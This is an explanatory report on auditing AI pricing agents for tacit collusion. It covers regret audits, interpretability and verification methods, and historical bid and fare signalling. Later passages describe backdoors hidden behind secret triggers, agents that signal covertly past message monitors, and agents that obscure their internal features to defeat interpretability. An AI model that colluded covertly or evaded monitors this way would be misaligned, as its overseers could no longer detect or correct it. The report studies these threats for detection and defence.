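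Under that assumption, a frozen agent can fail the audit even if its price is competitive. If seller 1 charged exactly 0.50 in every round against a rival at 0.55, its price would be fully competitive and it would earn 0.159. But the audit would assume that a price of 0.45 would have sold to every customer and earned 0.35. The estimated regret would be 0.19, and the seller would fail because it never tried other prices.

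The auditor also adds an error margin, so that a seller with too little data can't pass by luck. To be sure of enough data, the number of rounds must be at least

T ≥ 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × p̄/r)² × (1/π + 1)²,

where k is the number of prices, p̄ is the highest price, r is the permitted regret, α is the chance of error, and π is the lowest probability that the algorithm gives to any price it uses. With 19 prices up to 0.95, a permitted regret of 0.006, a 5 percent chance of error and a lowest probability of 1 percent, this comes to about 1.8 trillion rounds. The formula gives a worst-case guarantee and fewer rounds may be enough, but *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* acknowledges that the bound is large and recommends the audit mainly for online markets with very frequent sales.

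Banerjee tried the refined audit on a deliberately competitive learner whose price ended close to the Nash price. After 10,000 rounds, one seller's estimated regret was 0.024, well below the audit's limit of 0.1, but the seller failed because the error margin was about 481. Failing this audit is therefore poor evidence of a coordination strategy unless the records are long enough to make the error margin small.

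### When the auditor does not know the seller's costs

Regret depends on the seller's cost, which a regulator may not know. The audit therefore uses whichever cost in a plausible range gives the seller the lowest regret. In the example, if the range includes 0.30, seller 1's price of 0.60 is the best in the table at that cost, so its regret is zero. That price is still too high if the seller's cost is really 0.10.

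*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* found that this can happen without anyone entering a false cost. Two Q-learning sellers with no memory and the correct costs played this market for a million rounds, and in most of the 100 runs they settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65. The lower-cost seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.10, but about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. If the maximum allowed regret were 0.006, the seller would fail if the auditor knew its cost and pass if the auditor considered 0.30 plausible.

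The 2020 market has the same weakness. The trained agents often charged 1.78, which under the market's demand formula would be the Nash price if each unit cost about 1.35 to make instead of 1. A regulator that couldn't rule out a cost of 1.35 would have to treat that price as competitive. Regulators could narrow the range of possible costs by investigating the firm, or by requiring suppliers of pricing software to log the cost each firm enters, though the log would depend on firms entering their costs honestly.

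### What a pass rules out

If the regulator does know the cost and has enough data, a pass means that the seller was not giving up much profit by failing to undercut its rival during the audited rounds. Forced price changes can miss such forgone profit. Suppose two agents in the 2020 market both charge 1.78 because each would punish the other for undercutting. Either could earn about 0.032 more per round by undercutting if the other's price stayed the same. That gain is its regret, so both fail a strict audit even if no punishment ever takes place. The audit ignores how the rival would respond, so fear of retaliation does not excuse a high price.

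A seller can also pass the audit with high prices by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less. For instance, a hotel that knows demand is weak at weekends could charge the same rate all week. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* accepts this gap because an auditor can only infer what a seller knows from how its prices vary. High prices can also persist when a seller that passes competes with one that sets its prices at random, although the second seller would fail its own audit.

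A pass is also weak evidence of how an agent would behave in other circumstances. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* gives the example of a seller that flips a coin to decide whether to run a collusive algorithm or a competitive one. If the coin selects the competitive algorithm, the seller should pass, even if the auditor knows about the coin. Similarly, an agent with a punishment rule could pass if its rival priced competitively throughout the audit, and later use the rule against another rival.

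## Looking for punishment inside a neural network

An agent with a punishment rule can pass an audit of its past prices if it never had reason to use the rule. The rule would still be in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed once the policy is frozen. An examiner who could read the weights would not have to wait for a rival to cut its price and trigger the rule.

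Nobody appears to have published a study that traces a punishment through the components of a pricing agent's neural network. Banerjee tested deep Q-networks through a simplified summary of recent prices, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso audited tables. The closest precedents are studies of game-playing agents, in which researchers looked for the components responsible for planning ahead.

### The parts of a punishment mechanism

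To punish a rival, a network has to detect that the rival has departed from its usual price, lower its own price in response, and (unless the punishment is permanent) raise it again later.

To detect a departure, the network needs more than the rival's last price, which is normally one of its inputs. A price of 1.60 is an undercut if the two agents have settled on 1.78, but not if they have settled on 1.60, so the network has to compare the rival's price with the settled one. If the punishment continues after the rival has raised its price again, something also has to record the earlier cut. A recurrent network can keep that record in the activations it carries over from one round to the next. The record can also be outside the network. The permanent punisher that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso built by hand used its own last price as the record, so an examiner who searched such an agent for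 a stored memory would find none.

A component that lowers the price after a rival's cut is hard to identify as punishment, because a competitive firm would also cut its price. Punishment might take the price below the competitive response, or keep it low after the rival's price has recovered. But an agent can also punish just by dropping from a high price to the competitive one, so the examiner also has to explain why the agent doesn't undercut its rival while the rival's price is high.

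An agent may not need a separate component, such as a timer, to end the punishment. Two agents that play win-stay, lose-shift go back to the high price because their low prices match.

### Probing, replacing and disabling

To look for a record of an undercut, a researcher could collect price histories that end in the same prices, with an undercut a few rounds earlier in half of them, and train a probe on the network's activations to tell the two halves apart. The researcher should also train a probe on the raw price histories. If the activation probe does much better, the network has probably computed something about the undercut and not just passed its inputs along. If it does no better, that is only weak evidence against a record, as with any failed probe.

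Activation patching tests whether the network uses the record. The researcher runs the network on two similar histories, one with an undercut and one without, then copies one component's activations from the run with the undercut into the run without it. If the price falls, that component carries information about the undercut to the output.

This test works better if both histories end in the same prices and only one contains an earlier undercut, because even a competitive agent will respond to a difference in the rival's last price. A competitive agent might still lower its price if the earlier undercut changes its forecast of the rival's next price, so the researcher would have to check whether any reasonable forecast justifies so large a cut.

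Ablating a component means disabling it by setting its activations to zero or to their average. If the agent still charges its usual price with the component disabled, but no longer retaliates when the rival undercuts it, the component is part of the punishment. The researcher could then retrain the rival against the altered agent. If the rival now learns to undercut, but did not when trained against the original agent, the threat of punishment had been keeping the rival's price up. If disabling the component changes nothing, that is evidence only about that component.

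### How researchers found plans in a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes across a walled grid onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of what its moves would do. The agent behaved as though it planned, but a collection of simpler habits might have produced the same behaviour. Researchers face a similar ambiguity when a pricing agent appears to punish.

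Bush and colleagues first decided that planning would require the agent to form plans, evaluate them by their consequences, and act on them. They guessed that, for each square, the network would represent which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all, and from which direction the agent would next step onto it. Small probes could predict both from the activations far more accurately than probes given only the board. When the researchers displayed the probes' predictions over a whole level, they saw routes growing forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent dropping routes that turned out to be blocked.

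The researchers then tried to change the agent's plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' learned directions to the agent's activations to make it take the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded in each of the network's three layers.

| Change to the activations | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
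|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, learned direction | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random direction | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, learned direction | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random direction | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random changes often had a success rate of about 30 percent, so a success rate means little without that comparison. To run the same experiment on a pricing agent, researchers would add the direction for "the rival has undercut" while the rival's price stayed the same, then check whether the agent cut its price more often than after random changes.

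Looking inside a network can also reveal the purpose of behaviour that seems pointless from outside. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that their agent sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave the network more time to compute before it committed to a move. The network's activations predicted the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead.

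*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the work with probes, directly inspected all 96 of the network's channels, each a grid of activations laid over the board. It classed 59 as holding parts of the plan. Erasing what these had stored from the previous step caused a 57.6 percent drop in the share of levels solved. Erasing the other 37 caused a 10.5 percent drop, while erasing a random 37 of the plan channels caused a 41.3 percent drop.

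Taufeeque and colleagues also examined the weights between the channels. Some weights extend a route one square at a time, and others make competing routes suppress one another. Negative signals at walls and targets stop a route from growing, and a punishment mechanism might need a similar stop signal. The researchers found the same kinds of weights in four other separately trained networks. Changing the channels directly redirected the agent's own movement in 53.2 percent of attempts, compared with 20.7 percent for changes based on probes. The probe-based changes worked less often because the probes also relied on channels that merely correlated with the plan.

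This is probably the most complete account of a learned strategy in a network of that complexity, but the researchers could not label 21 of the 96 channels. Their conclusion that the agent plans doesn't depend on those 21, whereas an examiner would have to account for every one of them to conclude that an agent has no punishment rule.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a much larger network, with 109 million parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers). The network comes from Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program that normally combines it with a search through possible moves. Jenner and colleagues removed the search and asked whether the network looked ahead by itself.

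Leela's network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. The researchers replaced them one square at a time with activations from a slightly altered board. In the tenth layer, replacing the activations for the square where the player's second move would land typically had an effect large enough to reduce the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 percent. The largest effect among the ordinary squares was less than a third as large in log odds. A probe could also identify the second move from the activations with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

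Jenner and colleagues wanted changes to the board that only a sophisticated player would notice, so they selected ones that had a large effect on Leela's preferred move but a small effect on a weaker network's. The same method would suit pricing research. An examiner could train a second pricing agent to compete, then select pairs of histories for which the suspect agent's response differs but the competitive agent's stays the same.

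The researchers also chose their puzzles to make look-ahead easy to find. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and the weaker network did not. This selection is reasonable for showing that look-ahead exists, and they don't claim that Leela uses it in every position. To show that a strategy is absent, an examiner would also need to test cases where it would be hard to find.

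A mechanism that researchers have located may not control what the network does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek found 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's intermediate layers ranked the correct move highest but its final output was a different move. Look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but the last layers shifted the output towards safer moves. When the researchers altered the activations to counteract that shift, the network solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles.

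A pricing network could likewise contain a working punishment mechanism that later layers override. Finding the mechanism would then not show that the agent punishes anyone. If the agent did not punish in a behavioural test, the mechanism could still be present, and the override might fail under other market conditions.

### Why explanations stay partial

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. Ruling out a strategy requires predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs, which researchers have achieved only for tiny networks.

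The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of small networks for testing how fully a network can be understood. One family learned to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The researchers calculated from the weights alone that a network with 10 parameters, given lists of two numbers, would err on about one list in 13,000, which matched its measured error rate. They think they more or less understand a network with 32 parameters. They failed with one that has 432 parameters and gives the right answer for 95.3 percent of lists of ten numbers. They worked out what five of its 16 neurons do (several track the largest number so far, leaving one out), but most of the other 11 are densely connected and have no such description.

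A pricing network can be small. One that takes in last round's two prices, passes them through 20 neurons and scores 15 possible prices has 375 parameters. The tables in the 2020 study were nine times larger, but each cell had a meaning by itself, which a single weight in a network usually doesn't.

The network may also have learned a method that nobody thought to look for. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using a method based on Fourier transforms that researchers understood only in retrospect. A search for a component that means "the rival has undercut" could miss a punishment that the network computes in some less obvious way. Convincing labels can also be wrong or useless. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* extracted features from language-model agents during training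 on Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Some features described high-level strategies, but in two user studies, even features that seemed helpful could be worse than useless to people. An examiner who labels a feature "retaliation" would therefore still need to test that label.

Backup components are another difficulty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, notes that a network may use redundant pathways for one task. Suppose two components can each trigger a price cut on their own. If the examiner disables only one, the agent still retaliates, so testing the components one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither triggers retaliation.

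Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate a related problem with a toy circuit that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Three of its parts output x₂, x₁ and x₁ again, and the circuit combines them with XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The result is

x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₁ = x₂,

because the two copies of x₁ cancel. Removing either copy breaks the result, which makes each look essential, but removing both leaves it intact. To be safe, an examiner would have to test combinations of parts. The Sokoban network's 96 channels form 4,560 pairs, 142,880 triples and about 8 × 10²⁸ combinations in all.

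A component can also be inactive on every input in the test. Disabling a component that responds only to two undercuts in a row, for example, has no effect in tests of single undercuts. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that explanations based on a network's response to a particular input hold only for that input, whereas an analysis of the weights applies to all inputs. But the Alignment Research Center could not complete such an analysis for 432 parameters. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe the step from observing parts of a network to inferring a mechanism as a general bottleneck.

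### What a network verifier can certify

An examiner can sometimes prove something about a network without understanding it. A network verifier is a program that takes a network, a range of inputs and a description of forbidden outputs. It either proves that no input in the range gives a forbidden output or reports that one may. For networks built from straight-line pieces, such as those whose neurons output either zero or a weighted sum, the answer can be exact.

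In the 375-parameter pricing network, each of the 20 neurons switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of the two prices. Twenty lines divide a plane into at most 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 regions, and within each region every output is a linear function of the prices. An examiner could check all 211 regions and know exactly what the agent does at every pair of prices, even if prices vary continuously. A network with 64 neurons that takes in eight rounds of both firms' prices could have up to about 7 × 10¹⁴ regions. For larger networks, verifiers usually calculate bounds on the output instead, which is faster but can leave a question undecided.

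The examiner must also state what to prove. Let f(h) be the price that an agent sets after history h. One option is to prove that

|f(h) − f(h′)| ≤ 0.01

for any two histories with the same prices for the agent itself, whatever the rival charged. Such an agent hardly reacts to its rival, although the tolerance has to be small, because slight reactions could build up over many rounds through the agent's own past prices. Another option is to prove that the agent always stays close to the most profitable one-round reply to its rival.

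An honest competitor would fail the first test because it responds to its rival's prices, and an agent with high prices would fail the second. The kind of agent in dispute responds to its rival and charges high prices, so it fails both. A verifier could still prove narrower claims about it, for instance that no single undercut of a given size brings its price below a certain level.

Hadad and colleagues offer a way to carry out the first kind of proof, which compares two runs. They join two copies into one larger network and verify the difference between their outputs, and they used this to certify that a small circuit gives nearly the same output as the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs. In their experiments on image-recognition networks, circuits that had been checked only on samples could stop matching the full network after tiny changes to the input. However, the certified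 regions were neighbourhoods of particular images, and a pricing examiner needs a result that covers every history.

A certificate can also be valid but apply to a different program from the one that runs. *TorchLean* (2026) warns that this can happen when, say, the proof is about a network with the wrong input format. It addresses this by defining the network in Lean, a system in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and using the same definition to run and verify the network. In a pricing system, the proof would also have to cover any code that rounds or limits prices, or that prepares the history before the network receives it.

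### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to use an understanding of how a network works to prove facts about its behavior on all inputs without running every one.

The experiment used 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, each with about 8,300 parameters. Each transformer read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and had to output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough for a computer to try them all and calculate each transformer's exact accuracy.

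The researchers then found that the transformer gives each number a weight, called attention, that grows about 3.4-fold with each step up in value. The largest number therefore dominates, and the transformer copies it to the output. If a transformer with this structure is right on certain simple inputs, each with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied inputs related to them, so the proof has to check only the simple ones. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof assumes the worst possible value for it.

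| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees, on average | Approximate calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Use part of the explanation | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

The middle proof takes about four million times less calculation than trying every input, but it shows only that the network errs on at most 4.7 percent of inputs. The true figure is 0.08 percent. If the network were a pricing agent and an "error" were a punishment, the proof would not rule out punishment after up to 4.7 percent of histories. The method works with other sets of inputs and other measures, so the examiner could make the result more useful by counting only histories that contain an undercut.

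Proofs of this kind also test explanations rigorously. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound. A vague or mistaken explanation gives a poor bound. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the method to networks that had learned to combine operations such as rearrangements of four or five objects. It argues that earlier explanations did not fully account for these networks' behaviour, and its own explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs.

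Worst-case errors multiply across layers, which is the main obstacle to proving useful bounds for larger networks. If each layer can double the error from the layer before and adds 0.01 of its own, the bound after ten layers is 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 10. The real errors may largely cancel, but we can't assume that in a proof without justifying it. Gross and colleagues found that compounding errors could make a bound worthless even for their one-layer transformers, when they simplified several parts of a model separately.

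People also had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a procedure that could in principle generate such proofs. It starts from a crosscoder, a second network that breaks down the activations of several layers into a shared set of features. In tests on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, the procedure gave meaningful bounds for single layers of one type, but not for the whole model.

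Another approach aims for a good estimate instead of a guarantee. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) calculates a network's average output from its weights by tracking how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this was in some cases over 100 times more efficient than running random inputs. Its advantage grew for rarer events, so this kind of estimate would suit punishments that hardly ever happen. But these networks were untrained, with random weights. ARC says that even matching the efficiency of random sampling on the trained 432-parameter network would be a major breakthrough.

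AI systems could do much of the proof-writing, and Lean would reject a faulty proof whoever wrote it. But nobody seems to have published an AI-written proof about a trained agent's strategy yet. Faster proof-writing would help most where a short proof exists and nobody has had time to find it. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors fail to build up across a network's layers. If they are right, there may often be no short proof for an AI system to find.

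### Behaviour that someone has hidden

Theorists have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains certain kinds of network can plant behaviour in them that no feasible examination will detect. So no examiner can promise to find every hidden strategy in every network.

The result depends on someone choosing the weights to hide the behaviour behind a secret trigger that outsiders have no practical way to guess. Ordinary reinforcement learning isn't designed to hide behaviour. A learned punishment also has to respond to price cuts that rivals might actually make, or it would not deter them, so an examiner has a good idea of which triggers to try. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that learned punishments are undetectable. They can be very hard to find even when nobody has hidden them, as the 432-parameter network suggests.

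The theorem matters more if a firm or a software supplier might have tampered with an agent. A supplier could give two firms agents that price competitively until they exchange a secret sequence of prices, and coordinate from then on. An examiner could guard against this by checking the firm's code for anything that would plant the behaviour again, training a new agent from that code and the firm's data, and having the firm use the new agent in the market. The new agent might still learn to punish by itself, and the examiner would have to look for that with the same incomplete methods.

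## Signals carried by prices and messages

Agents might learn to signal to each other even if nobody has planted a secret sequence of prices. A signal works by changing another agent's information or expectations, and it has no effect unless that agent responds. An examiner therefore has to study the receiver as well as the sender. Punishment is different, because a price cut reduces a rival's profit whether or not the rival responds to it.

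### Sending a signal and responding to it

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes signalling from listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and positive listening if some message from another agent changes its behaviour.

One measure of positive signalling is speaker consistency, which compares an agent's message m with its own next action a:

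speaker consistency = Σ p(a, m) × log [p(a, m) / (p(a) × p(m))].

The sum covers every pair of action and message, and p(a, m) is the share of rounds in which that pair occurs. If messages and actions are unrelated, p(a, m) equals p(a) × p(m) and the sum is zero. If an agent takes two actions equally often and always announces which one it will take, the sum is log 2, or one bit.

To measure positive listening, Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication. The researcher keeps the situation fixed, replaces the message the receiver gets, and records how its choice of action changes:

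causal influence = Σ p(m) × p(a | m) × log [p(a | m) / p(a)].

Here a is the receiver's action, and p(a | m) is its probability after the researcher has inserted message m. The researcher holds each situation fixed during the calculation, then averages the result over many situations, because pooling them first can hide the effect of a message. For example, if the best response to "I will go left" is left in half of the games and right in the other half, a measure that pools all the games would show no link between message and action, even if the receiver used every message.

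Lowe and colleagues then showed that agents can signal without anyone listening. They trained pairs of neural-network agents on one-round games in which the payoffs changed randomly each time and both agents sent a message before acting. The agents' messages predicted their own actions, as though they were announcing their plans. The researchers then trained new pairs and replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, so that the messages could not possibly be useful. Speaker consistency hardly changed:

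| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages delivered normally | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Messages scrambled | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The apparent signals came from the agents' design. Each agent used the same layers to choose its action and its message, and those layers had learned to separate situations by the action they called for. The messages reflected that separation by accident, and the effect mostly disappeared when the researchers gave messages their own network. In the normal games with two actions, changing the message had almost no effect on the receiver in 89 percent of cases. The receiver could already predict the other agent's action from the payoffs.

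A pricing agent that also writes product descriptions or discount labels could produce accidental signals in the same way. Finding that its labels predict its next price would therefore not be enough to show that it has a coordination strategy.

Prices are harder to judge than these messages because a price directly affects the rival's profit. A firm usually charges more when its costs rise, so its price depends on something only it knows, and even a competitive rival responds to that price. Both measures would therefore be positive for two firms that compete normally. The examiner needs to find a response that competition doesn't explain, and very small price differences are a good place to look. In the market that Calvano and colleagues built, if a rival raises its price from 1.780 to 1.783, the most profitable one-round reply rises by only about 0.001. An agent that changed its price by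 much more than that would be treating the last digit as a message.

### Messages in auction bids and airline fares

Bidders in a US government auction of mobile-phone spectrum used last digits in this way. The auction ran from August 1996 to January 1997 and offered 1,479 licences in 493 numbered markets. Bids were in whole dollars, often in the hundreds of thousands or millions, so choosing the last three digits cost bidders almost nothing.

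*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes how two bidders, USWest and McLeod, competed for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. McLeod also had the high bid, $287,000, for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa. USWest had not recently bid there, but in round 59 it offered $313,378. McLeod had to pay $58,000 more than its earlier bid to retake Waterloo, and it kept bidding on Rochester. USWest then bid $62,378 for another licence that McLeod held, in Marshalltown, Iowa. McLeod retook that licence too but stopped bidding on Rochester, and USWest won it.

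The bids on Waterloo and Marshalltown punished McLeod by raising its costs. Their last three digits, 378, signaled to McLeod what the punishment was for. If those digits had been random, the chance of both bids ending in 378 would have been one in a million.

Six of the 153 bidders regularly used coded or retaliatory bids, and they won about 40 percent of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. In the two blocks of licences open to all bidders, these six paid $2.52 per person covered, while the others paid $4.34. After adjusting for differences between markets, Cramton and Schwartz estimated these prices at about $3.05 and $4.42. Yet the licences that bidders won after a visible signal weren't noticeably cheaper than similar ones. Cramton and Schwartz think that bidders signalled mainly where competition was unusually strong, and that the threat of retaliation lowered prices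 elsewhere. They caution that their evidence is circumstantial and that some apparent signals may be coincidences.

In 1998 the US government sued three of the bidders, alleging that they had used coded bids to agree with rivals not to bid against each other (Department of Justice, *Justice Department Sues Three Firms Over FCC Auction Practices*). All three settled without admitting or denying guilt (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Settles PCS Bid-Rigging Cases*, 1998).

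Airlines allegedly sent messages even more cheaply, by publishing fares that customers could not yet buy. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company* (1994) describes a company, owned by the airlines, that collected their fares and distributed them at least once every working day. An airline could attach a "first ticket date" to a fare, the earliest day customers could buy it. According to the department, an airline would propose an increase by filing higher fares with a future first ticket date. If its rivals filed the same fares with the same date, they all raised their prices together. If not, the airline could postpone the date or withdraw the fares without having lost any customers.

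The airlines also used footnote codes to link fares on different routes. In April 1989, Delta offered a discount on all its flights between Dallas and Chicago, but American wanted discounts on only a few. American matched Delta's discount but gave it a last ticket date a few days away. It then filed the same fares, with the same footnote code and last ticket date, between Dallas and Atlanta, both Delta hubs. A Delta employee called this "obvious retaliation". Delta restricted its discount to two flights, and American withdrew the Atlanta fares before their last ticket date. The department took the early withdrawal as evidence that the date was a message to Delta, not information for customers. Some travellers then paid as much as $138 more for a round trip.

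The department said it had found more than fifty such agreements, covering hundreds of routes. The airlines settled without a trial, and the settlement banned first ticket dates and most last ticket dates for ten years. It also banned duplicate or empty footnotes, and fare codes that conveyed anything except the type of fare and its terms. But it let airlines charge any fare they chose and take rivals' public fares into account, so they could still signal through the fares themselves.

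In both cases, investigators could recognise the signals because the digits and dates had little or no commercial purpose. Travel agents' computers didn't display the airlines' footnote codes. Someone examining a pricing agent can look for similar features, such as outputs that rivals can see but customers can't, or price changes too small to affect sales.

### Why a record of messages may not be enough

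A sender could avoid suspicious digits and dates. Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, proved that two senders can produce exactly the same distribution of messages even though only one sender's messages depend on private information. A monitor that sees only the messages and the receiver's actions can do no better than chance at telling these senders apart, however much data it collects. A record of messages shows how often the agent sent each one, but not what the agent knew when it sent them. The record can settle whether the messages depend on private information only if that information or the message never varies.

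This result shows what is possible in theory, not that ordinary training produces such senders. Over several rounds, the sender has to match the distribution of the whole sequence, because a monitor may notice a pattern across rounds even if each round looks normal. The sender also needs enough natural variation in its outputs to hide a signal. Language has plenty, but a frozen agent in the 2020 market has none, because the last round's public prices fully determine its next price.

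The result also assumes that the monitor can't match messages with the private information behind them. An examiner with a copy of a pricing agent can do this by changing only one private input, such as a stock level, and checking whether the price changes in a way that competition doesn't explain.

The receiver may be easier to detect than the sender. If it uses a hidden signal, it must act differently on messages that look equally ordinary to an outsider, so its activations must differ somewhere between reading the message and acting on it. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which activations were used to identify collusion between language-model agents, while monitors that read only the transcripts and had no examples of the signals could not identify it.

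A receiver's weights can sometimes prove that messages don't affect it. Lowe and colleagues point out that this is the case when every weight connecting the message inputs to the network is zero. Nonzero weights prove little, because in their experiments the weights were about as large for messages as for payoffs, yet the agents mostly ignored the messages. Removing the messages from a trained network isn't a reliable test either, since the unfamiliar input may disrupt the network even if the messages carried nothing useful.

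Searching for listening inside a larger network has the same weakness as searching for punishment, because the examiner may not recognise what the network computes. Schroeder de Witt (2026) adds in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that agents can defeat interpretability by deliberately obscuring their internal features. Tests in which the examiner imitates another agent could also fail if the agents can verify who is sending a message.

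### Limiting how much a price can carry

Regulators or market operators could instead limit how much information an agent is able to send. An agent that chooses among 15 prices can convey at most

log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9 bits

per round, because the price cannot carry more information than it takes to say which of the 15 it was. *L3M* (2026), a design for software that runs AI agents, uses the same principle to protect confidential data. A choice among N options carries at most log₂ N bits, however much the agent read before choosing.

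This bound is much easier to establish than a proof that the agent never signals. The examiner only has to count the options, and the result holds for every possible policy, including any the agent learns later. To show that a particular agent never uses the channel, the examiner would have to understand how it chooses its price in every situation.

The ceiling falls if the agent has fewer prices to choose from, or if the market operator sometimes replaces the agent's choice with a random price. The figures below assume that the operator draws random prices from the same 15 options and that nobody knows which prices are random.

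| Design | Most information per round |
|---|---|
| 15 prices | 3.9 bits |
| 15 prices, 10 percent replaced at random | 3.1 bits |
| 15 prices, 50 percent replaced at random | 1.1 bits |
| 4 prices | 2 bits |
| 2 prices | 1 bit |

The frequency of price changes matters just as much. An agent that chooses among 15 prices every hour could send up to 94 bits a day, while one that chooses among four prices once a day could send only two.

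Replacing prices at random is expensive. In the 2020 market, a firm whose rival charges the Nash price earns about 0.22 per round if it does the same, but about 0.18 on average if it draws one of the 15 prices at random. Replacing half of its prices would therefore reduce its profit by about 10 percent. Customers would also pay more, because the 15 prices average 1.70. If the firm always chose the Nash price, replacing half of its choices would raise its average price to about 1.59, which corresponds to a collusion index of 0.25. Smaller random changes would cost less but disguise only small signals. A shorter list of prices avoids the randomness but makes it harder for a firm to adjust to its costs and demand.

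A shorter list of allowed prices might not reduce coordination either. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that agents charged higher prices when they had 15 options than when they had 50 or more, although limited training probably explains much of that difference. In the study by den Boer and colleagues, agents could choose between only two prices, so each could send at most one bit per round, and many still learned to punish each other.

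Schroeder de Witt argues that limiting how much information can leak does not necessarily limit the harm. He starts from a problem that the computer scientist Butler Lampson described in 1973, in which a program that handles a customer's secrets could leak them through the exact amount of its bill. Limiting the size of the leak might be enough if the program leaked at random. But a strategic sender would use its few bits for whatever mattered most, and a receiver with the same background knowledge might understand them without prior arrangement. For two sellers, the most valuable message may be "raise prices now", which takes one bit.

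The limit also has to cover every channel. After the coded bids, the US spectrum auctions stopped letting bidders type their own amounts. In some later auctions, bidders chose from a list of nine bids, which carries at most 3.2 bits, compared with about 10 for three free digits. But they could still signal by choosing which licence to bid on. Bajari and Yeo (2008), in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, give an example from a 2006 auction. Cavalier Wireless bid on a Hawaii licence that T-Mobile had been winning. T-Mobile retook Hawaii and, for the only time in the auction, bid on a licence that Cavalier held in Columbia, Missouri. Cavalier retook Columbia and never bid on Hawaii again.

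An auction in 2008 went further and hid the bidders' identities, which made it harder to know whom to punish. Bajari and Yeo compared bids in four auctions and concluded that the new rules probably reduced tacit collusion, though the licences and the industry had also changed. Smaller firms objected to anonymity, saying that their lenders relied on knowing who else was bidding. Peter Cramton, writing on behalf of AT&T, argued that anonymity would make the auction less efficient.

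The timing of price changes can affect collusion more than their number. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos let two Q-learning agents change their prices at random times. Agents with no memory stopped colluding when they rarely changed prices at the same time. Agents that saw only their rival's average price since their own last change also needed closely matched timing to collude. But agents that saw the rival's current price kept colluding even when their timing was unrelated.

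Western Australia has required petrol stations to change their prices simultaneously, once a day, since 2001. The rule gives each station only one chance a day to signal through its price, but it also coordinates the timing of their price changes and makes their prices easy to compare. Conjeaud and colleagues report that most academic studies associate the rule with higher prices and tacit collusion.

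## What deception detection shows about ruling things out

Researchers have looked for deception in language models far more often than for coordination in pricing agents. In both cases, an examiner wants to treat a negative result as good evidence that nothing is there. The work on deception gives some idea of how far current methods are from justifying that.

### A probe for dishonesty

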